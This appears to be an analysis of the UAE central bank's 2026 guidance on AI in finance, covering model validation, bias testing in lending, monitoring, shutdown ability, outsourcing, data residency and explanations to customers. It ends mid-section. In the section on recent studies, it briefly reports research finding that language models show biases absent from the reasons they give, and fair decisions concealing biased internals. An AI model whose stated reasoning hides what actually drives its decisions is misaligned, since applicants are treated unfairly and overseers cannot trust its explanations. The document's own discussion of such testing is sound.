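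Independent validation must include a review of the model's design and a numerical test of its results. If an outside firm supplied the method, someone else must validate it. For retail customers, banks should validate scorecards in the higher-risk tier every year and monitor them every three months. In the lower tier, they should validate scorecards every three years and monitor them every six months. These intervals are recommendations, but banks must fix serious defects within 12 months and report any that remain after six months to the board and the CBUAE.

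A bank cannot simply copy its MMS tiers into the AI inventory as risk ratings. The tiers depend largely on materiality, which the MMS define as the financial scope a model covers, such as the total value of the loans, whereas the Guidance Note is mainly about consumers. A model for small emergency loans to low-paid workers might cover a tiny part of a bank's lending and fall into the lower tier, yet a wrong refusal could be very serious for the applicant.

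The two inventories also differ in content. The MMS inventory covers models that support decisions, including spreadsheet models that contain no AI, and it retains models the bank no longer uses. The AI inventory should include AI systems that don't support decisions, such as a tool that drafts emails. A bank could keep both inventories in a single register, with a column showing which text applies to each entry.

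### What the MMS mean for insurers and other firms

These duties do not bind insurers, finance companies or exchange houses, although Axxion tells insurers that the Guidance Note "imports binding obligations" from the MMS and other texts. An examiner could still ask an insurer that has no model committee how it governs its claims models.

The MMS are the best available indication of what the CBUAE considers good practice. An insurer with many pricing and claims models could reasonably adopt most of their structure, and it probably has actuaries who can validate models they did not build. A small exchange house would gain little from a separate model committee.

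### Do rules from 2022 fit generative AI?

The MMS fit loan-scoring models well but LLMs badly, and they may not cover every LLM. The Central Bank of the UAE defines a model as a method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates", which describes a credit score but not a chatbot's reply. But the MMS also list "Artificial Intelligence" as a model type, without qualification. An LLM that assigns a risk score to an applicant is almost certainly a model under the MMS, but it is doubtful whether one that drafts letters is.

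Several mandatory provisions are difficult to meet where the MMS do apply:

- **Parameters.** Banks must document all of a statistical model's parameters. A scorecard may have 20, but an LLM has billions, and many suppliers keep them secret. Even a complete list would tell a validator almost nothing.
- **Understanding.** A bank that does not fully understand a method from an outside supplier must not treat it as fit for purpose. Nobody fully understands how LLMs arrive at their answers.
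- **Outside data.** Where a bank can collect its own data, it may use a ready-made model calibrated on external data only for a short time. No bank has enough text to train an LLM, so general language tasks may fall outside this restriction. Credit scoring probably does not, because banks have their own repayment records.
- **Accuracy.** Validators must compare predictions with what actually happened. That works for loan defaults, but there is no single correct version of a letter to a customer.

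Other parts of the MMS are easy to apply to LLMs. A bank can assign an LLM an owner, define its permitted uses, test it with extreme and erroneous inputs, and keep a plan for returning to the previous system. It can also validate the whole application instead of the underlying model. If an LLM sorts complaints, for example, employees can sort a sample by hand and compare the results.

In the US, by contrast, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 model risk guidance in April 2026 with a version that excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). They called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and left banks to choose suitable controls through their own risk management. The new guidance still covers other kinds of AI. It is also unenforceable in itself, so a poor fit with generative or agentic systems would have mattered less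 than in the UAE, where a bank that uses an LLM as a credit model and cannot document the model's parameters may be breaching a mandatory standard.

The CBUAE could remove the difficulty by stating how the MMS apply to generative AI. For now, a cautious bank could use an LLM to extract payslip figures that employees can check against the originals, and leave the scoring to a conventional model that the bank can document.

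## How should AI systems be tested, monitored and stopped?

Under Section 3 of the Guidance Note, an LFI should not deploy or keep using an AI system that discriminates against or manipulates customers. The firm should train its systems on data that represent its customers and test those systems for bias. Sections 5 and 6 cover data, updates, monitoring and a person's ability to stop a system at any time. The Guidance Note does not specify protected groups, a measure of fairness or a pass mark, so each firm has to choose its own and be ready to defend those choices.

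### Discrimination, manipulation and representative data

Section 3 applies to systems already in use, so passing a test before launch is not enough. If an insurer's claims model starts to underpay one group in its third year, the insurer should correct or withdraw the model.

Bias tests are a poor way to find manipulation, because a system can manipulate every group equally. Suppose a bank's app learns to offer expensive credit on the days when a customer's balance is lowest. Men and women might accept the offers at the same rate, so the app would pass a bias test. To find the problem, the bank would have to check what the app is built to maximise and how many borrowers later complain or fall behind on repayments.

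UAE lenders have particular difficulty getting representative data. The central bank removed the AED 5,000 minimum salary for personal loans in 2025 (Khaleej Times, *Some UAE banks still set minimum salary requirement of Dh5,000*, 2025). A scoring model trained on older loans probably has data on very few borrowers who earn less than that, so its estimates for them are unreliable.

A wider version of this problem affects every lender. Banks have repayment records only for the applicants they approved, so they don't know how those they refused would have repaid. The CBUAE's 2021 guidelines advise firms to test their data for this selection bias. One remedy is to make small loans to some applicants the model would narrowly refuse, and see how they repay.

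### How often should a firm test for bias?

Firms should test for bias "once a year or each time" a model changes materially. The word "or" leaves two readings:

- **Both.** The firm tests every year, and again after any material change.
- **Either.** The firm picks one of the two schedules and keeps to it.

The second reading allows odd gaps in testing. A bank on the yearly schedule could test a model in January, replace it in February and run the new one untested for 11 months. If it instead tested only after changes, it might never retest a model it left alone, even if its customers had changed completely. A cautious firm will therefore test every year and also after changes.

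"Materially" is also open to argument. Retraining a model on new data is probably a material change, and correcting a spelling mistake in a chatbot's greeting is not. Changing the score an applicant needs for a loan is harder to classify, because the model stays the same. But the new cut-off could affect one group much more than another, so the bank should treat the change as material.

### Whom does UAE law protect?

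Two binding texts help to fill the gap on protected groups. One is the Central Bank of the UAE's *Inclusion*, the part of the Consumer Protection Regulation and Standards on equal treatment. The other is the UAE government's *Federal Law by Decree No (34) of 2023* (2023), a criminal law against discrimination, hatred and extremism. Their lists differ:

| Ground | Consumer Protection Standards | 2023 law |
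|---|---|---|
| Religion | Listed | Listed |
| Gender | Listed | Listed |
| Race, colour, ethnic origin | Not listed, but "minority groups" count as vulnerable consumers | Listed |
| Age, income level, marital status | Listed | Not listed |
| Disability | Covered by separate provisions | Not listed |
| Nationality | Not listed | Not listed |

Under the Standards, LFIs must act fairly towards all consumers "regardless of" the listed characteristics. The sensible reading is that a lender may use income and age where they bear on repayment, but must not treat poorer or older people worse than that justifies. Lenders have to use income because a Central Bank of the UAE regulation caps personal loans at 20 times the borrower's salary or total income. They also use age, because UAE nationals must usually finish repaying by 65 and expatriates by 60, according to Emirates 24/7's *How to get a personal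 loan in the UAE*.

The 2023 law carries much heavier penalties. Discrimination is punishable by at least a year in prison and a fine of AED 500,000 to AED 1 million. A manager faces the same penalties if an employee commits the crime in the company's name and for its benefit and the manager knows about it. The definition of discrimination covers any "distinction, restriction, exclusion or preference" on a listed ground, which is wide enough to include refusing loans to members of one religion.

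It is much less clear whether the law covers a statistical disparity that nobody intended. Most of its articles concern blasphemy, hate speech and extremist groups, and none mentions automated decisions. But a manager who learns from a bias test that a model is rejecting applicants because of their ethnic origin, and leaves it running, is in a worse legal position than one who didn't know.

### Nationality, salary and employer

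Neither list includes nationality, though it is probably the most important characteristic in UAE lending. Several banks openly set different terms by nationality. In December 2025, First Abu Dhabi Bank offered personal loans of up to AED 5 million to UAE nationals and up to AED 2 million to expatriates, according to Khaleej Times. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's interest rates started at 5.24% for nationals and 6.49% for expatriates.

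Banks have a commercial argument for such differences, because an expatriate who loses a job may have to leave the country. Under the 2021 guidelines, a model should not systematically disadvantage a group without a "clearly documented justification". A bank that relies on the risk of departure should therefore have figures showing that the risk is real and large enough to explain the difference. Nationality also overlaps with ethnic origin, which the 2023 law does protect.

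Deleting nationality from a model's inputs would not remove its influence, because salary and employer carry much of the same information. In 2017, about 68% of employed non-Emiratis in Dubai earned less than AED 5,000 a month, compared with 0.8% of employed Emiratis, according to Dubai Statistics Center's *UAE, Dubai*. These figures are old and cover one emirate, but the difference is so large that it has very likely persisted.

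Employers matter in a similar way. Emiratis have better working conditions than migrants mainly because more of them work in the public sector, according to *The United Arab Emirates' labour market*, a paper held by the London School of Economics. Lenders often favour public-sector employers. First Abu Dhabi Bank expects borrowers to work for the government, a semi-government body or a "reputable" private company. Mashreq Bank required borrowers to earn at least AED 5,000 if they worked for a company on its approved list and AED 10,000 if they didn't.

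A rule like Mashreq's does not mention nationality, but a Dubai lender that applied the higher minimum to everyone in 2017 would have excluded about 80% of non-Emirati workers and 6% of Emirati ones. A model trained on past approvals would learn similar patterns from salary and employer alone.

Fairness tests usually compare applicants with similar finances. If Emirati and Indian applicants with the same salary, debts and type of employer have the same approval rate, the model looks fair. But salary may already reflect unequal treatment, which this comparison would miss. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, cites Gulf surveys from 2013 to 2017 in which senior professionals with Asian passports earned 26% less than holders of Western passports in equivalent roles.

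A lender can learn more by comparing the groups with and without adjusting for finances. It can also rebuild the model without the employer field. If accuracy hardly falls and the gap between groups narrows, keeping the field will be hard to justify.

### How one model can pass and fail

Whether a model looks biased can depend on the measure used. The table shows an invented example in which a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups and, unrealistically, knows who would repay.

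| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 600 (60%) | 420 (42%) |
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Would repay, and approved | 560 (70%) | 390 (65%) |
| Would not repay | 200 | 400 |
| Would not repay, but approved | 40 (20%) | 30 (7.5%) |

One common measure divides one group's approval rate by another's. For Group B relative to Group A, the result is 42 ÷ 60 = 0.70, which suggests a large disparity. This is well below 0.80, which US agencies have long used as a rough warning level in hiring cases.

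Another measure counts only the people who would repay. The lender approves 70% of them in Group A and 65% in Group B, a small gap of five percentage points and a ratio of 0.93. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twenty.

The two results differ mainly because fewer people in Group B would repay. If the lender approved 70% of Group B's repayers and 20% of its non-repayers, as it does in Group A, it would approve 500 people and the ratio would rise to 0.83. So 100 of the 180 missing approvals come from the difference in repayment. The other 80 come from stricter treatment of Group B, and 30 of those 80 people would have repaid.

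The lender cannot easily satisfy both measures. To approve 600 people from Group B while still approving 70% of its repayers, it would have to lend to 180 people who would default, compared with 40 in Group A. That would be expensive for the lender and could ruin some of the borrowers.

The Guidance Note does not specify which of these measures to use, so a bank could report the second while an examiner calculates the first, and both would be testing for bias. The 2021 guidelines go a little further. They state that firms should define what makes a model fair, and they suggest monitoring false positives and false negatives. If an approval counts as a positive, the false positives are the non-repayers whom the lender approves (20% and 7.5%), and the false negatives are the repayers whom it refuses (30% and 35%).

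For credit, the second measure seems the better main test because it measures whether people who deserve a loan get one. But it depends on knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid, which a lender can only estimate, for instance from loans they later repaid elsewhere. The approval ratio needs no such estimate and works well as a warning sign. A firm could use both, as long as it sets its thresholds before it sees the results.

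Bias tests are less reliable at small firms. With a tenth as many applicants, chance alone would produce a gap of five points or more about half the time. An exchange house or a small finance company may need to combine several years of data to get a meaningful result.

### What recent studies of language models found

Studies of LLMs in lending have found bias, though not always in the expected direction. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) gave several open-source models loan applications with identical financial details but different racial indicators, and found systematic differences in their recommendations. The paper acknowledges that lenders don't normally let an LLM decide loans directly, but argues that similar disparities could arise in more sophisticated systems and be harder to detect.

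*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested models for biases that do not appear in their explanations of their reasoning. In its loan-approval task, five models favoured female applicants. Across all three tasks, all 22 gender biases it detected in six models favoured women. The paper cautions that other differences in the test applications may have influenced the direction of these biases. A bank can't check an LLM for bias just by reading the reasons it gives, because those reasons may omit the bias.

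The most relevant result for the UAE is a bias against non-English names in AI agents that process mortgage applications. *MortarBench* (2026) inserted payments from differently named people into bank statements and found that the models classed payments from people with non-English names as foreign far more often than those from people with English names, with an average gap of 58.3 percentage points. The paper's own agent reduced the gap only to 33.1 points. Writing Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names in Latin letters reduced the bias only to about the level for Spanish and French names.

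Arabic and South Asian names are common in the UAE. If a bank there used such an agent to check income, it might wrongly mark rent from a tenant in Sharjah as money from abroad and ask the applicant for more documents. The applicant might still get the loan, so a test of approvals alone would miss the problem. The bank could find it by copying the *MortarBench* method, which requires little more than a set of bank statements and a list of names.

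*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a fuller test, in which an LLM answers mortgage applications with "approve" or "deny". The test compares Black and White applicants within each band of credit scores, and records the model's confidence as well as its decision, because fair decisions can conceal bias inside a model. If the model approves both groups, but one of them only narrowly, a small change to the cut-off or the instructions could make it start to treat them differently. A UAE bank could run the same test with nationality or gender instead of race.

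*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* warns that telling a model to ignore race or nationality may mask the bias without removing it. A bank that tries this fix should at least repeat the test with wording and names that it did not use while writing the instruction.

### Data, stress tests and automatic updates

Under Section 5, firms should know the provenance of their data, meaning where the data came from and how they reached the model. For example, a lender that discovers one branch recorded bonuses as salary for two years needs to know which models were trained on those records. Under the 2021 guidelines, firms should also archive the original datasets for at least five years, where relevant.

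Firms should also stress-test AI systems periodically for bias and unintended consequences. A stress test uses conditions the firm has not yet faced, rather than the current customers used in an ordinary bias test. For example, a bank could simulate a month in which construction companies pay wages three weeks late. If the model then rates thousands of labourers as bad risks but hardly changes its ratings of office workers, the bank has found a problem before it happens.

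Some AI systems update themselves as new data arrive, and firms should check such updates before they take effect. A firm can let the system update a copy, run the copy on a fixed set of test cases, including those from the bias test, and put it into use only if it passes. The firm should keep the old version so that it can switch back to it if needed.

A fraud model that changes slightly every night may never change "materially" from one day to the next, but the small changes can add up to a material one by the end of the year. The firm should therefore compare each update with the last version it fully tested, rather than with the previous day's version.

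### Drift, challenge and repair

Under Section 6, firms should also monitor their models for drift, which happens when their customers change or when the same kinds of customers start to behave differently. For instance, when rents rise, people on a given salary find it harder to repay.

Firms can detect the first form quickly. Many lenders use the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each band, such as a salary band, with the share when the firm built the model:

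PSI = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose 10% of a bank's applicants earned under AED 5,000 when it built its model, and 30% do now that the official minimum salary no longer applies. The population stability index is 0.2 × ln(3) + (−0.2) × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.9), or about 0.27. Lenders often treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift. A bank that dropped its own minimum salary in 2025 could easily see a change of this kind.

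The index shows that the applicants have changed, but the bank needs repayment records to tell whether the model is wrong about them, and these take months to build up. In the meantime, it can watch for earlier signs, such as a rise in complaints or in the number of decisions that loan officers overturn.

Someone other than the model's developers should examine the results and be able to challenge them. Banks already have binding duties of this kind under the Central Bank's MMS, which says an effective challenge includes prompt action by the developers. Independent reviewers can start by looking for relationships in the model that are false or make no sense, as the 2021 guidelines suggest. For example, a credit model that gives better scores to people who apply on Tuesdays has probably learned a coincidence in the data.

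Under the 2021 guidelines, firms should be able to detect errors quickly, correct them promptly and report material ones to those concerned. Correcting a model doesn't help applicants who were already refused, so a careful lender would also run their applications through the corrected version and contact anyone whose result changed.

### Stopping an AI system

Under section 6(f), a person should be able to stop an AI system at any time. The 2021 guidelines already contained a narrower provision that firms should be able to suspend "material" AI applications promptly, for example after a security breach or a malfunction. The 2026 wording, "clear and immediate ability", is stricter about speed.

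In practice the firm needs a named person with the authority to stop each system, and a deputy for nights and holidays. If that person has to wait for a committee, the firm cannot stop the system immediately. The firm should also write down in advance what would justify a stop, such as an error rate above a certain level, because few employees will want to switch off a profitable system on their own judgement.

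The switch has to work even if the AI system fails. A stop button inside the supplier's software is of little use if that software has frozen, so the bank should also be able to cut the connection from its own side. It is also useful to be able to stop part of a system, such as automatic refusals, while the rest keeps running. Firms should practise full and partial shutdowns, ideally when business is quiet.

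A bank also needs a plan for serving customers when it stops an AI system. This is easy for a chatbot, since customers can call or write to an employee. It is harder for a fraud filter that checks every card payment. Letting all payments through without the filter would help criminals, while blocking them all would leave customers unable to buy food. The bank could instead use simple rules that stop only large or unusual payments.

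For lending, the fallback might be the previous model, a basic scorecard or a team of loan officers. Staff numbers are the main limit on using loan officers. An online lender that receives 2,000 applications a day would need 80 officers to replace its model fully if each could assess 25 a day. A lender with ten officers could assess the most urgent applications and tell the other applicants how long they will have to wait.

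Part of this is now binding. The operational risk regulation that took effect in September 2026 requires institutions to identify their critical operations and set a maximum acceptable interruption for each, according to Rasheed. Depending on the institution's business, these operations include payments, account access, salary processing and cards. If a bank sets a two-hour limit for card payments, its fallback for the fraud filter has to be running within that time. The bank must also notify the CBUAE promptly of a major incident.

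Rasheed's list does not include loan decisions, although "other essential services" might cover them at some firms. A lender that stops a faulty credit model and takes no applications for a week may therefore breach no binding limit. It would still have followed the recommendation in Section 6(f), and a week without new loans is often better for customers than wrong refusals over the same period.

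## Who answers for AI bought from an outside supplier?

Under Section 6(e) of the Guidance Note, a licensed financial institution (LFI) should remain responsible for AI that it outsources. Section 9 describes how the LFI should choose, test and check its suppliers. Banks and insurers must already follow binding rules on much of this, including limits on sending customer data abroad.

### Responsibility stays with the firm

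If a purchased AI claims tool underpays a driver, the insurer has to answer to the driver and to the Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE). The CBUAE's *Risk Management and Internal Controls Regulation for Insurance Companies* makes an insurer "fully responsible" for the risks of any activity it outsources. Banks have the same duty under their own outsourcing regulation, on the CBUAE's *Other Regulations* page.

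The insurer can try to recover its losses from the supplier, but only as far as the contract allows. Suppose the tool underpays 3,000 claims by AED 400 each and the contract caps the supplier's liability at a year's fees, AED 300,000. The insurer owes its customers AED 1.2 million and must bear at least AED 900,000 of that itself.

The insurers' regulation defines outsourcing as an arrangement in which a provider performs an activity that the insurer would otherwise perform itself, so not every purchase of AI counts. Having a supplier assess claims on its own servers fits this definition. Buying software that the insurer installs and runs itself arguably doesn't, but the Guidance Note's expectations would still apply because Section 9 also covers outside suppliers.

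### What Section 9 adds to the binding rules

Al Tamimi writes that insurers "must" conduct due diligence on AI vendors and secure audit rights. The Guidance Note uses "should", but binding texts already impose similar requirements on most points. The table compares Section 9 with the insurers' regulation, its accompanying Standards and the Central Bank of the UAE's *Consumer Protection Standards*.

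| What an LFI should do under Section 9 | Closest binding duty for an insurer |
|---|---|
| Carry out due diligence on the supplier | Examine the supplier's ability, expertise, controls and finances |
| Secure rights to audit the supplier and obtain information | Give the CBUAE access to the supplier by contract, including site visits |
| Document its choice of supplier | Keep a register of all outsourcing; have the board or a board committee approve material arrangements |
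| Test the AI before deployment | Validate bought models for the insurer's own circumstances |
| Arrange an independent cybersecurity review every year | Have outsourced technology that uses personal data audited regularly |
| Aim to hold bought models to in-house standards | Oversee material outsourced activities as closely as internal ones |
| Use a range of suppliers where feasible | No direct equivalent |

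The duty to validate bought models uses the same definition of a model as the banks' MMS, so it covers a tool that scores claims for fraud but probably not one that only summarises police reports. Section 9 is not limited to tools that meet this definition.

### One claims tool, three companies

Suppose a motor insurer in Dubai buys a claims tool from a local software company. The tool reads the claim form, the police report and the repair estimate, and recommends a payout. To do this, it sends the text to an LLM that its US developer runs on servers in the United States. The insurer has a contract with the software company, and the software company has one with the LLM's developer, but the insurer has no contract with the developer.

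The insurer should begin by asking which model the tool uses and where it runs, since a sales brochure may mention neither. Without the answers, the insurer can't carry out proper due diligence, because it hasn't identified the company that most affects the tool's quality.

The insurer must then decide whether the outsourced activity is material, meaning that disruption could significantly affect its business or risk management. A tool that handles most motor claims probably qualifies. In that case, the insurer must obtain the CBUAE's non-objection beforehand and submit summaries of its risk assessment and due diligence. The CBUAE generally does not permit insurers to outsource "core insurance activities", so a tool that advises the insurer's own claims handlers should be easier to defend than one that settles claims alone. The corresponding restriction for banks expressly includes the management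 of credit.

**What the insurer can demand.** The Central Bank of the UAE's Standards for insurers prescribe many of the contract terms. The software company must agree to:

- give the insurer unrestricted access to its own data, including when the contract ends;
- report data breaches without undue delay;
- use subcontractors only to the extent and on the conditions stated in the contract;
- keep confidential data from anyone the insurer or customer has not authorised;
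- admit the CBUAE's inspectors and give them the information they need.

Under the Consumer Protection Standards, when data is shared with the customer's consent, the contract must also bar the recipient from using it for unauthorised purposes. The insurer should specify that these include training AI models. The insurer would also be wise to add terms that the rules do not prescribe, such as notice before the model changes, continued access to the old version for a period, and the results of the supplier's own tests.

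Prescribed terms help a small insurer negotiate, because it can truthfully tell the supplier that it is not allowed to sign a contract without them. Simmons & Simmons' *New Outsourcing Regulation for Banks Operating within the UAE* makes a similar point about banks, whose mandatory terms make some matters non-negotiable.

When an insurer buys software built on another company's AI model, it is not the model developer's customer. The developer may refuse to disclose its training data, the model's parameters or the details of its internal tests, which it may regard as trade secrets. It may also refuse to let the insurer's auditors into its offices and offer a standard security report instead. The software company can't pass on to the insurer any rights that it didn't obtain from the developer.

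The binding rules apply only partly to the developer. If a subcontractor handles confidential data, the insurer must ensure that the subcontractor complies with the applicable requirements. But the prescribed inspection clause gives the CBUAE access to the "service provider", here the software company, and it is unclear whether the clause must also cover the developer.

Under the Guidance Note, an insurer should aim to hold a model it buys to its in-house standards, but the note doesn't specify what the insurer should do if the developer withholds the information those standards require. Read strictly, the note means the insurer should not buy the model. A more practical reading is that the word "aim" allows the insurer to accept other evidence when the usual evidence is unavailable.

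The best substitute is to test the whole tool from outside. The insurer could run 400 closed claims through it and compare its recommendations with what experienced handlers paid. Half the claims could include police reports in Arabic, to check whether the tool reads them less well. The insurer should also submit some claims twice, because an LLM can give different answers to the same text. These tests can show how often the tool is wrong on familiar kinds of claims, but not why it is wrong or how it will treat unusual ones. If the insurer can't accept that uncertainty for large injury claims, it can limit the tool to minor repairs.

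### Must customer data stay in the UAE?

Section 5(c) of the Guidance Note deals with keeping data in the UAE, but the binding requirement is in clause 6.1.6.3 of the Consumer Protection Standards. That clause, which lists no exceptions, requires all LFIs to "hold and store" their data on consumers and transactions in the UAE, "as prescribed by the Central Bank", and to keep a secure backup in a separate location.

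The clause alone doesn't make clear whether a firm may send a copy abroad for a few seconds while keeping the original in the UAE. The outsourcing rules are clearer. An insurer must always keep its master system of record, meaning all the data it needs for its core activities, in the UAE. To share customers' confidential data outside the country, it needs both the CBUAE's approval and the customer's prior written consent. Banks have nearly identical duties under *Article 6* (2021) of the Central Bank of the UAE's outsourcing regulation for banks.

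These rules imply that a copy can be shared abroad, but only under strict conditions. The customer must also acknowledge in writing that foreign courts may access the data. The supplier must be based in a country that can protect the data at least as well as the UAE does, and the data must not be stored where secrecy laws would prevent supervisors from seeing them.

As an exception, the UAE branch of a foreign bank or insurer may keep its main records abroad if the CBUAE approves and the branch updates a copy in the UAE at least daily. The branch still needs approval and consent before sharing confidential data.

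A separate law on health data applies to medical claims. It generally requires the data to stay in the UAE, but Hogan Lovells lists insurance coverage and claims among the permitted reasons for a transfer abroad. A copy must still remain in the country, according to Taylor Wessing (2021). An insurer that meets these conditions would presumably also need the CBUAE's approval and the patient's consent, because the two sets of rules apply separately.

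### Options when the model runs abroad

The insurer in the example can't simply switch the tool on, because every claim would send confidential data to the United States. It has several ways to proceed:

| Option | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use the same model from a UAE data centre | Finding a cloud provider that offers it, and checking that no staff abroad can see the data | The model may not be available locally |
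| Run a downloadable model | Installing it on computers in the UAE | The insurer or its supplier needs the hardware and skills |
| Remove identifying details | Stripping the text before it leaves the country | Some details may still identify the customer |
| Obtain approval and consent | Applying to the CBUAE and asking each customer in writing | Customers who refuse need another process |
| Keep customer data out of the model | Using it only for general work, such as drafting template letters | The tool can no longer assess claims |

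Removing names is often not enough to make customer data non-confidential. Data are confidential if someone with access could identify the customer by using other information that person has or is likely to obtain. A claim without a name may still contain a number plate, or describe a crash that was in the newspapers. If the insurer replaces all such details with codes and keeps the key in Dubai, it can reasonably argue that the developer receives no confidential data. The insurer would be safer putting this argument to the CBUAE before relying on it.

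Under the Consumer Protection Standards, customers must give consent freely, and the firm must tell them that they can refuse. If an insurer delayed the claims of everyone who refused, it would struggle to show that the other customers had consented freely. It therefore needs enough claims handlers to deal properly with customers who refuse.

Keeping data in the country has its own risks. In March 2026, drones hit an Amazon data centre in the UAE during Iranian attacks, and banks suffered outages. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank restored its mobile banking after 48 hours, but The National (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the data-centre fire had caused the outage.

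The CBUAE responded by issuing short-term certificates that let banks move some data abroad, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026). Bank executives told Unlock Blockchain, a trade news site, that the CBUAE was considering requests for backup systems abroad case by case and had not changed its policy permanently. A firm can therefore ask for flexibility in an emergency, but it shouldn't build a claims process that depends on getting it.

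### When a foreign government cuts off a model

A firm can suddenly lose access to a model it buys from a supplier. On 12 June 2026, four months after the CBUAE issued the Guidance Note, the US government told Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that restricting use by nationality was difficult, so Anthropic switched both models off for every customer.

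Fable 5 was back worldwide by 1 July, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5 returned on narrower terms. Anthropic said it had been cleared for release to US organisations, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). A UAE insurer would have waited about 19 days to regain access to Fable 5, and could not have counted on regaining access to Mythos 5 at that point.

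The practical damage in the UAE was probably small. Anthropic had launched the models only days earlier, so few firms could have built a tested claims process on them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. But a similar order against a model that an insurer had used for two years would be much more disruptive.

A contract offers little protection here, because a developer that obeys its government's order may well not be in breach. Hosting the model in the UAE solves the data problem, but it wouldn't have preserved the insurer's access, since the order applied to foreign nationals everywhere. To keep access, the insurer would have needed control of a working copy, such as a downloadable model already running on its own computers.

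Insurers and banks already have a binding duty to consider that political or legal changes could stop a foreign supplier from performing, and to manage that risk through their choice of suppliers and countries, their contracts and their continuity plans. For the insurer in the example, a basic plan would be to keep a second model that it has already tested, or enough staff to assess urgent claims by hand.

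### Do several suppliers help if they share a model?

Using several suppliers reduces the risk much less if they all depend on the same model. Suppose, for example, that on any given day a supplier's own software has a 2% chance of being down, the model behind it has a 3% chance, and these failures are independent.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance that no tool works |
|---|---|---|
| One tool | 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 | 4.9% |
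| Two tools, same model | 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.02² | 3.0% |
| Two tools, different models | (1 − 0.98 × 0.97)² | 0.2% |

A second supplier protects the insurer if the first goes bankrupt or raises its prices, but offers almost no protection if the model both suppliers use fails. The two tools may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement on a claim is weak evidence that the claim was assessed correctly.

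Even the 0.2% is optimistic, because different models can fail at the same time. Two US developers could fall under the same export order, and two models could run in the same data centre. Pairing one US model with a downloadable model on the insurer's own computers would be more robust than using two US models, even if the downloadable one were less capable.

The CBUAE's outsourcing standards for banks require them to address the concentration risk that arises when different suppliers rely on the same subcontractor. The outsourcing rules for insurers do not expressly mention this risk, and the Guidance Note's wording about a range of suppliers could lead an insurer to count suppliers and overlook the models those suppliers rely on.

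The required registers may not reveal the problem either. For each arrangement, banks and insurers must record at least the supplier, the dates, the service, whether it involves confidential data and whether it is material. They do not have to record the underlying model. An insurer could have five AI tools from five companies, all running on one model, and its register could meet the minimum without showing this. Adding the model and its hosting location to each entry in the AI inventory would fix that with little effort.

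A second AI supplier may not be feasible for a small insurer, because each additional model needs its own tests and instructions written for one may work badly with another. The insurer might do better with one supplier whose tool can switch between two models, provided it has tested both. But if many firms rely on the same few models, no single firm can remove the risk to the whole market. The CBUAE is better placed to see this risk because it can ask every bank and insurer for information on outsourcing, but it would have to ask which models their suppliers use.

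## What should customers be told, and how can an AI decision be explained?

Under Sections 4(a) and 4(b) of the Guidance Note, an LFI should be open with customers about its use of AI and able to explain how its AI systems reach decisions. This applies especially to high-impact decisions and to customers dealing with an AI application, such as a chatbot. Disclosures should be in plain Arabic and English, with telephone support in the UAE's major languages. Section 2(f) gives SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) as an option for explaining a model. SHAP divides a model's output among its inputs.

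### Three things a customer may want to know

The Guidance Note runs together three kinds of information. A lender could easily provide one of them and not the others:

| What the customer learns | Example | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| That the firm uses AI | "An AI model helps us decide on loan applications." | Before applying |
| How the system works in general | "The model estimates the risk of missed repayments from your income, debts and repayment record." | Before applying |
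| Why it reached one decision | "We refused your application mainly because of your existing debts." | After the decision |

Pinsent Masons says the guidance expects firms to give consumers information about "the logic behind AI-assisted decisions", which could mean a general description of how the system works or the reasons for each individual decision. A bank can publish one general description for all customers, but to give individual reasons it has to keep each applicant's data and the version of the model that assessed them. A refused applicant can't do much with a general description, because it contains nothing about their own case to check or dispute. Axxion lists the ability to request an explanation of an AI decision among the guidance's expectations, alongside human review, so a cautious firm will prepare individual reasons for every high-impact decision.

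Binding rules already require written reasons in some cases, such as when a bank or insurer rejects a claim or complaint. Under the regulation that took effect in September 2026, a refusal of finance to a small business must also be in writing and include reasons, unless financial-crime concerns or another law prevent it, according to the legal podcast Law Update. Neither rule clearly covers a bank's refusal of a personal loan, but the customer could complain, and the bank would have to give written reasons if it rejected the complaint.

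Telling customers that AI is involved is simpler, but not always straightforward. A chatbot with a human name and photograph could mislead customers even if the bank's terms and conditions mention AI, so it should identify itself as AI at the start of the conversation. Customers who deal only with a loan officer may not realise that the officer consults an AI score, so the bank should tell them.

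### Languages and telephone support

The Guidance Note uses "should" for its transparency measures, although Gulf News reported that "Transparency is mandatory". Some of these measures are, however, mandatory under the CBUAE's Consumer Protection Standards, which require all disclosure information to be available in Arabic and English through every channel, from branches to mobile apps. The CBUAE also requires firms to provide the information in a format that suits customers with disabilities. A notice that AI helps decide loan applications very likely counts as disclosure information, so a bank that published it only in English would risk breaching the Standards.

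Individual reasons are harder to provide in two languages than a standard notice. If a language model writes the Arabic and English letters separately, the two letters may give different reasons for the same refusal. A safer method is to have the system choose from a list of approved reasons written in both languages.

Telephone support covers more than the two written languages. Hindi, Urdu, Malayalam, Bengali and Tagalog are plausible choices for many retail firms, and an exchange house that serves mostly Nepali workers would have good reason to add Nepali. The person who answers also needs to see the reasons for the decision. Otherwise the customer will only hear the general description again in another language.

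### How SHAP works

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. It applies a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. In credit scoring, the members are inputs such as debt and income, and the winnings are the difference between an applicant's predicted risk and a typical predicted risk.

The contribution of input *i* is:

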